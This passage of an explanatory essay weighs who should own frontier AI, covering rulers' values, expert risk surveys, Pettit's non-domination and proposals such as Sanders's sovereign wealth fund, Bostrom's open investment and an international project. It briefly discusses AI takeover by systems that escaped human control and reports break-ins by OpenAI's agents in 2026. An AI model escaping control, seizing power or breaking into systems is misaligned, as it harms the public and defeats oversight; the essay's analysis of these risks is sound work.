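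The rich don't always need to be forced to share, either. *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) found that Dutch millionaires were more generous to people with low incomes when those people had no way to punish them for being unfair. The money meant little to the millionaires, but it would also mean little to a ruler who owned the world. It is much less certain that rulers would divide their gifts equally. Billionaires now give to whatever they like, including museums and universities, and the people around them admire them for it.

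### Could they become wiser, or make deals?

Rulers might also adopt better values if they had time to think and AI to advise them. Many moral disagreements are partly disagreements about facts, which good advice could settle. Forethought doubts that this would bring everyone to the same view. It compares people who reflect on morality to people who walk in different directions from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

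Forethought also argues that if there is one correct morality, it may seem so strange to a ruler that they would refuse to follow it, and if there isn't one, different people have little reason to end up with the same values. A ruler may not even want to reflect on their values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are wrong.

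This is a strong argument against expecting the best possible future, but a weaker argument that people would suffer, because a ruler who is wrong about fundamental philosophical questions can still want everyone to have enough to eat.

Several rulers could also trade with each other. Suppose one mostly wants a comfortable, traditional life for people on Earth, and another cares about creating happy lives in distant galaxies. If the first took Earth and the second took the galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought argues that a good cause might do well through such trades even if only a small minority of those in power support it.

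A larger ruling group is more likely to include someone who cares about a given cause. If 1% of people care about a cause, a single ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of caring about it. Among seven rulers chosen independently, the chance that at least one cares is about 7%, and among 1,000 it is almost 100%. Founders choose their colleagues, so seven founders probably have less varied values than seven strangers. Forethought accordingly lists concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to good trades.

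Trade can also cause harm. A ruler who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a ruler who does care hands over territory. People outside the ruling group would have nothing to trade, so their interests would count only if one of the rulers cared about them.

### A human ruler or an AI one?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than a takeover by AI. He is not sure that people should accept a human dictator even if the alternative were AI that had escaped human control.

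Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI to be helpful and honest. But he adds that only some people and some AI systems would try to take over. An AI system that tried would be one whose training had gone badly wrong, which is a reason to expect it to have worse values than most AI systems. A person who tried would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely in AI. However, he suggests that a dictator who felt completely secure would have less reason to hurt anyone.

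Davidson's argument depends heavily on AI being as nice as it seemed in January 2025. He warned that developers would increasingly train models to complete tasks, which rewards success rather than kindness, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 make that warning look sensible. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better. A human ruler is at least likely to value some ordinary human things, such as friendship and games. Neither side thinks a human takeover would be good.

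### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, according to how likely they thought each level was. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

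Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the top three, which all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralisation, more than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

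The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. The chance of one from power centralisation fell to 11%. The chance of one from the race between developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. The experts apparently thought the risk from concentrated power would be harder to reduce.

These figures reflect both how likely rule by a few is and how bad it would be, so they don't directly answer whether it would be bad. If the experts thought there was a 36% chance of extreme concentration by 2030, for example, their 18% would imply that half of such cases end in catastrophe, but they weren't asked how likely such concentration was. The ranking is more trustworthy than the 18%, because the percentages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than most, and specialists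 tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### The kind master

Some people would object to rule by a few even if it made everyone rich. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that you are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, which he calls freedom as non-domination. He asks us to imagine a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master's mood lasts, so he has good reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. Many people think of freedom as the absence of interference, and by that definition the slave is free. Pettit concludes that he is not, because the master could interfere whenever he chose.

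A founder who sent everyone $8,000 a year, and could stop whenever he liked, would be a kind master in this sense. People might live well, but they would hesitate to criticise him. According to Pettit, a state pension is different if citizens can vote on it, challenge it in court and campaign to change it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two other philosophers of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, they say, the slave loses very little freedom. Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit asks for too much, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together and dominate someone, even in a democracy. But organising millions of people against a neighbour is much harder than giving an order as a sole ruler, so democracy and rule by one person still differ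 greatly in practice.

Someone who cares only about welfare can treat domination as a risk, and might accept it if the ruler were kind enough and certain to stay that way. Pettit thinks domination harms people even before the ruler does anything. His objection also doesn't depend on the ruler's wealth. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors, ever gained unchecked power over society, the objection would apply to them as much as to Musk.

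## Would another form of ownership do better?

Showing that ownership by a few wealthy people is dangerous is only half of an argument for changing it. The other half is an alternative that would be less dangerous and that somebody could actually set up. Four questions help in judging the candidates:

- Who could stop the release of a dangerous model?
- Who would receive the gains?
- How easily could one person capture the arrangement?
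- Could anyone set it up in time?

The answer to the last question could rule out many alternatives. If AI systems that can build their own successors are only a few years away, an arrangement that takes ten years to negotiate will come too late.

### Half of every company

Bernie Sanders introduced his plan in the U.S. Senate as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax of 50%, in stock instead of cash. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the market-oriented think tank American Action Forum, explains that the company would create new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The company would pay again whenever it issued more stock, so the public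 would always own half.

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses would first have to split off the AI part. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* bases its $7 trillion estimate of the fund's size on current valuations. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion, according to Newsday, and half of that is about 7% of the estimate. The estimate must therefore include much larger companies, probably chipmakers such as Nvidia.

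The public would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. If xAI kept SpaceX's share structure after the split, Musk's 82–88% of the votes would fall to 41–44%. A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal put to shareholders but could not pass one alone.

The commission would also appoint as many directors to each board as its shares entitled it to. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when that reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. That would be a clear improvement on SpaceX and Meta, whose directors owe their seats to the founder they supervise. But the bill does not require a company to submit a dangerous release to its board.

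Read literally, "half of every class" also includes the special shares that protect some companies from their investors. The government would receive a second Class T share in Anthropic and could claim a say in choosing the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust now picks. It would also get half of the stock that lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint directors. The bill doesn't explain how two holders would share these powers. Sanders aimed the bill at billionaires, but it could also weaken the Trust and the Foundation.

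The fund would aim to pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 and that xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of half that amount.

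Under this bill, the government would pay nothing for its shares, and the fund could not rescue a failing company. Fortune called a government stake in such companies a bailout, which would be a fair complaint if the government bought the shares. Sanders is right that taxpayers would not lose money they had put in, but they could lose payments they had come to rely on.

### Who would control the commission?

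The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own AI stock or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. They would serve five-year terms, during which the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

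Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court made that last protection nearly worthless. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the wording of that law, which matches the bill's. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A president could therefore probably dismiss any commissioner who voted against the president's wishes. Replacements would still have to come from the lists and win Senate confirmation, but the threat of dismissal might be enough to sway commissioners' votes.

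The Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve on the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A new draft could copy the Federal Reserve's design, but nobody knows whether the Court would accept that design for a body that sits inside the Treasury and votes shares in private companies.

Musk controls one leading developer, while a president who controlled the commission would have half the votes at every large American developer. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum points out that the commission's directors would share the same goals and tend to vote alike anyway. So although the bill would make it harder for a billionaire to capture a company, it would also help a president influence all of them.

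Sanders's bill is also unlikely to take effect soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, he will have to introduce it again. If it became law, companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses. OpenAI, which didn't have to split off a search engine or online shop, took more than five months to complete its restructuring after Altman announced the revised plan in May 2025.

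### A government that wants the share price to rise

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders’ worry about concentrated power but think public ownership could make it worse. A government that owned half of Nvidia would want Nvidia to sell more chips. It might relax regulations, tolerate the mistreatment of workers or hold back competitors to protect its investment. They argue that the large stakes Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns in oil companies have made the country slower to act on climate change instead of making the companies greener.

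In the earlier invented example, releasing a model early earns its developer $10 billion and causes an expected $50 billion of harm. If Americans owned half of the company, they would gain $5 billion. They would refuse the release if all the harm fell on them, but some of it might fall on other countries. If the harm were spread according to economic output, Americans would expect to lose $13 billion, because the United States has about 26% of the world's output, and they should still refuse. If it were spread according to population, they would expect to lose only $2.1 billion, since they are 4.2% of the world's people, and would profit from the release.

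So a public stake gives a country good reasons to prevent disasters at home but weaker reasons to prevent them elsewhere. Officials may also care more about next year's $1,000 payments than about a disaster that would probably happen after they leave office.

Sanders and Schneier would share the gains through taxes, such as one on the energy data centres use, and would influence the industry by building public models. Taxes are simpler than a fund and come with no votes for a president to capture. They don't fully remove the conflict of interest, because a government that depends on a tax also wants the taxpayer to prosper. They also don't give anyone new power to stop a release.

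### Smaller stakes

*Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman asked to see Sanders in early June and told him that the public should have equity in AI companies, though not 50%. President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public" that week. His administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders wanted a compulsory tax.

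Altman later suggested that every leading American developer give up a 5% stake, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining, Tom's Hardware reported. A stake one-tenth the size of Sanders's would pay at most one-tenth as much, or about $100 a year per American, and could not block company decisions. Sanders told the Associated Press that such offers were a way to "buy off the public".

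A government that owns part of a company and also decides when it may sell its products has a financial reason to approve them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported the talks about a government stake while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Altman had been interested in a public wealth fund before that, so OpenAI was not necessarily offering a stake in exchange for permission.

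### Letting the whole world buy shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping the companies private and letting far more people invest in them. Anyone in the world could buy shares, and so could foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for each country. Each company's home government would regulate safety and could halt development. But it would promise not to seize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it, which would rule out Sanders's bill.

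Bostrom has three main arguments for this:

- Courts and investors already understand property rights, which may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI.
- Foreign rivals who can share in the profits have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.
- The plan needs little that doesn't already exist. Alphabet and Meta were already listed when he wrote, and SpaceX and Anthropic have since joined them.

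To make the promise not to seize the company believable, Bostrom suggests placing data centres abroad, or giving several countries keys so that enough of them acting together could shut the data centres down. These measures would protect shareholders from a greedy government, but they would also make it harder for a responsible government to take over a company whose owner had become dangerous.

### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

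Bostrom argues that open investment would be more equal than a project belonging only to the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks and 0.96 for an American national project. The second figure comes from a short calculation:

1. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot how much of the project the bottom 10%, 20% and so on own together. Economists call this the Lorenz curve. If the area under it is *B*, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.
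2. Suppose Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, own equal shares of the project and nobody else owns any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 1.
3. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

The figure for stocks is a rough guess. Bostrom starts with 0.889, an estimate of the Gini coefficient for all wealth, and raises it slightly to 0.91 because stocks are more concentrated. By the formula above, the coefficient would be 0.91 if 9% of the world's people owned all the stocks equally. So open investment does better on this measure, but the comparison is between something like 9% of humanity and 4.2%.

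The Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of how much the very richest own, which is what Sanders complains about. In the American project, the 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would own about 24% of it (1 divided by 4.2). The richest 1% now own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger share of its stocks. Open investment would include more people than the American project but give a larger share to the richest.

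More importantly, Bostrom's figures compare profits, not votes. Suppose one person has a fraction *v* of a company's votes and the other votes are as unequally spread as the world's stocks. The area under the Lorenz curve is then 1 − *v* times the area for stocks, so the Gini coefficient for votes is 1 − (1 − *v*) × 0.09. With Musk's 82–88% of the votes at SpaceX, that is 0.98 to 0.99, which is more unequal than the 0.96 for the national project. Even this understates how concentrated control of SpaceX is, because a person with a majority decides every ordinary vote.

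Bostrom says that ideally votes would be widely spread too. But his example includes shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders. A founder with such shares would need only about 0.1% of the stock to outvote all the holders of one-vote shares combined.

The assumption that every American would have equal influence over the national project is also generous. Bostrom points out that even Harry Truman, while vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

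A rule of one vote per share would make the case for open investment much stronger. Musk would lose his majority at SpaceX, and Anthropic's seven founders would together have about 13% of the votes. Much of the power would pass to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already control about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies. Their clients are mostly universal owners, who have good reason to oppose a reckless release. But fund managers have rarely had to judge whether a product might kill people. One vote per share would also leave a company open to the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales warned about.

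### A national project

Some people want the American government to build AGI itself, as it built the atomic bomb. Bostrom gives Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as an example. Their best argument is that if one public project replaced the American companies, it could stop for months to test a dangerous model without an American competitor overtaking it. It could also protect the model with military security, and voters could eventually remove the politicians in charge.

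A national project would remove an outside check on the government. At present a company can refuse the government, as Anthropic did over surveillance and weapons, and the government can stop a company, as it did with Fable 5. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto". A national project would give the government both vetoes. In Forethought's coup scenario, Nathan Reeves carries out a successful coup from inside such a project without owning any of it.

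If the US government owned frontier AI, the gains would go to the Treasury, and so at best to Americans. The other 95.8% of the world's people would have no claim on them, and their governments would have more reason to race to develop AI themselves.

A national project would be expensive to set up. The US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. The government would also need the researchers, who can resign. A president might be able to set one up quickly in an emergency, but that is also when Congress and the courts are least likely to insist on safeguards.

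### An international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a project owned by several democracies. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

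The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. But releasing a model, publishing its weights or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a release, even the four smallest investors. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of the founders.

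On paper, an international project would make a dangerous release harder than any other option would. It would also be difficult for one person to capture, though half of its data centres would be on American soil and an American president might decide to ignore the treaty. The founders would own 67% of the project, countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ownership would be broader than in a national project, but most of humanity would still get only a small part of the gains.

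The proposal would deliberately create a monopoly, because MacAskill wants the project to have a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. If the project's safeguards failed, no equally capable competitor could check it. MacAskill is only tentatively in favour, and his main hesitations include concentration of power, bureaucracy and the novelty of the arrangement.

Speed is the largest obstacle to an international project. Bostrom notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that secrets would be hard to keep with staff from many countries. The original Intelsat also did not prevent competition, because the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network. MacAskill replies that countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared being left powerless. That is plausible, but the project would then probably begin during a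 crisis, with very little time to negotiate the protections that make it attractive.

### Publicly built models

Sanders and Schneier's AI Public Option would leave private companies alone. Public institutions would build and run their own models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a language model that Swiss university researchers built on an existing public supercomputer, using properly licensed data. It can't compete with the leading models on performance, but Sanders and Schneier say it is far more transparent.

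A public model could help with ordinary abuses. If a company slanted its chatbot or raised its prices, a school or hospital could switch to the public one. Several public models from different universities or states would also be hard for one person to take over. With a single official model, a government might be tempted to change the instructions overnight, as somebody did with Grok's in May 2025.

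A public model doesn't stop a private company from releasing a dangerous one, and it can't put much pressure on the leading companies while it is far behind theirs. To catch up, a government would have to spend billions on each new version, and a public laboratory at the frontier would have most of the dangers of a national project. Public AI can be set up in time only if it isn't meant to match the frontier models.

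### Publishing the weights

Governments could also require developers to publish their models' weights, so that the supply of open-weight models no longer depended on a few owners' choices. Once a model was published, nobody, including a president, could take it back from the public.

For the same reason, nobody could recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous, so the developer or a regulator would have to find the danger before publication. Anthropic has admitted that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Developers would also struggle to earn back the cost of training if they had to give every model away. That might slow the whole industry, which some critics would welcome.

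Publishing models after a delay would give developers time to earn money and defenders time to prepare, but the public would always have older, weaker models. If the best models doubled in capability every four months, a model published a year late would be one-eighth as capable as the newest. If they doubled every month, it would be less than one four-thousandth as capable. The public would therefore have the least protection when AI was improving fastest, which is when exclusive access would be most dangerous.

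Equal access to a model's weights doesn't give everyone equal power, because a company with 1,000 times as many chips as its opponents can run 1,000 times as many copies of the model.

### Comparing the options

| Arrangement | Who can stop a dangerous release | Who gains | Risk of capture by one person | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ownership | The company or its government | Mostly shareholders and staff | Already the case at SpaceX and Meta | In place |
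| Sanders's fund | The same, plus public directors if the board decides | Americans own half | Lower for founders, higher for a president | Unlikely |
| 5% public stakes | The same as now | Americans, slightly | Little change | Yes, if companies agree |
| Open investment, one vote per share | The company or its government | Shareholders worldwide | Low | Possibly, with new voting rules |
| National project | The government | Americans | High | Only in an emergency |
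| International project | Any four of the nine founders | Mostly the founders | Low if members obey the treaty | Unlikely without a crisis |
| Public models | The same as now for private models | Users | Low if there are several | Yes, below the frontier |
| Compulsory open weights | The developer or a regulator, before publication only | Users | Low for published models | Possibly, with a new law |

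A country could combine these options. It could tax AI companies to share the gains, limit founders' control by requiring one vote per share, and give a regulator the power to stop a release. None of this would require the government to own any company, and if one measure failed, the others could still work.

The regulator would be the hardest part to get right in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so a new AI safety agency would probably have the same weakness as Sanders's commission. State governments, courts and foreign regulators wouldn't have this weakness, because the president can't dismiss the people who run them.
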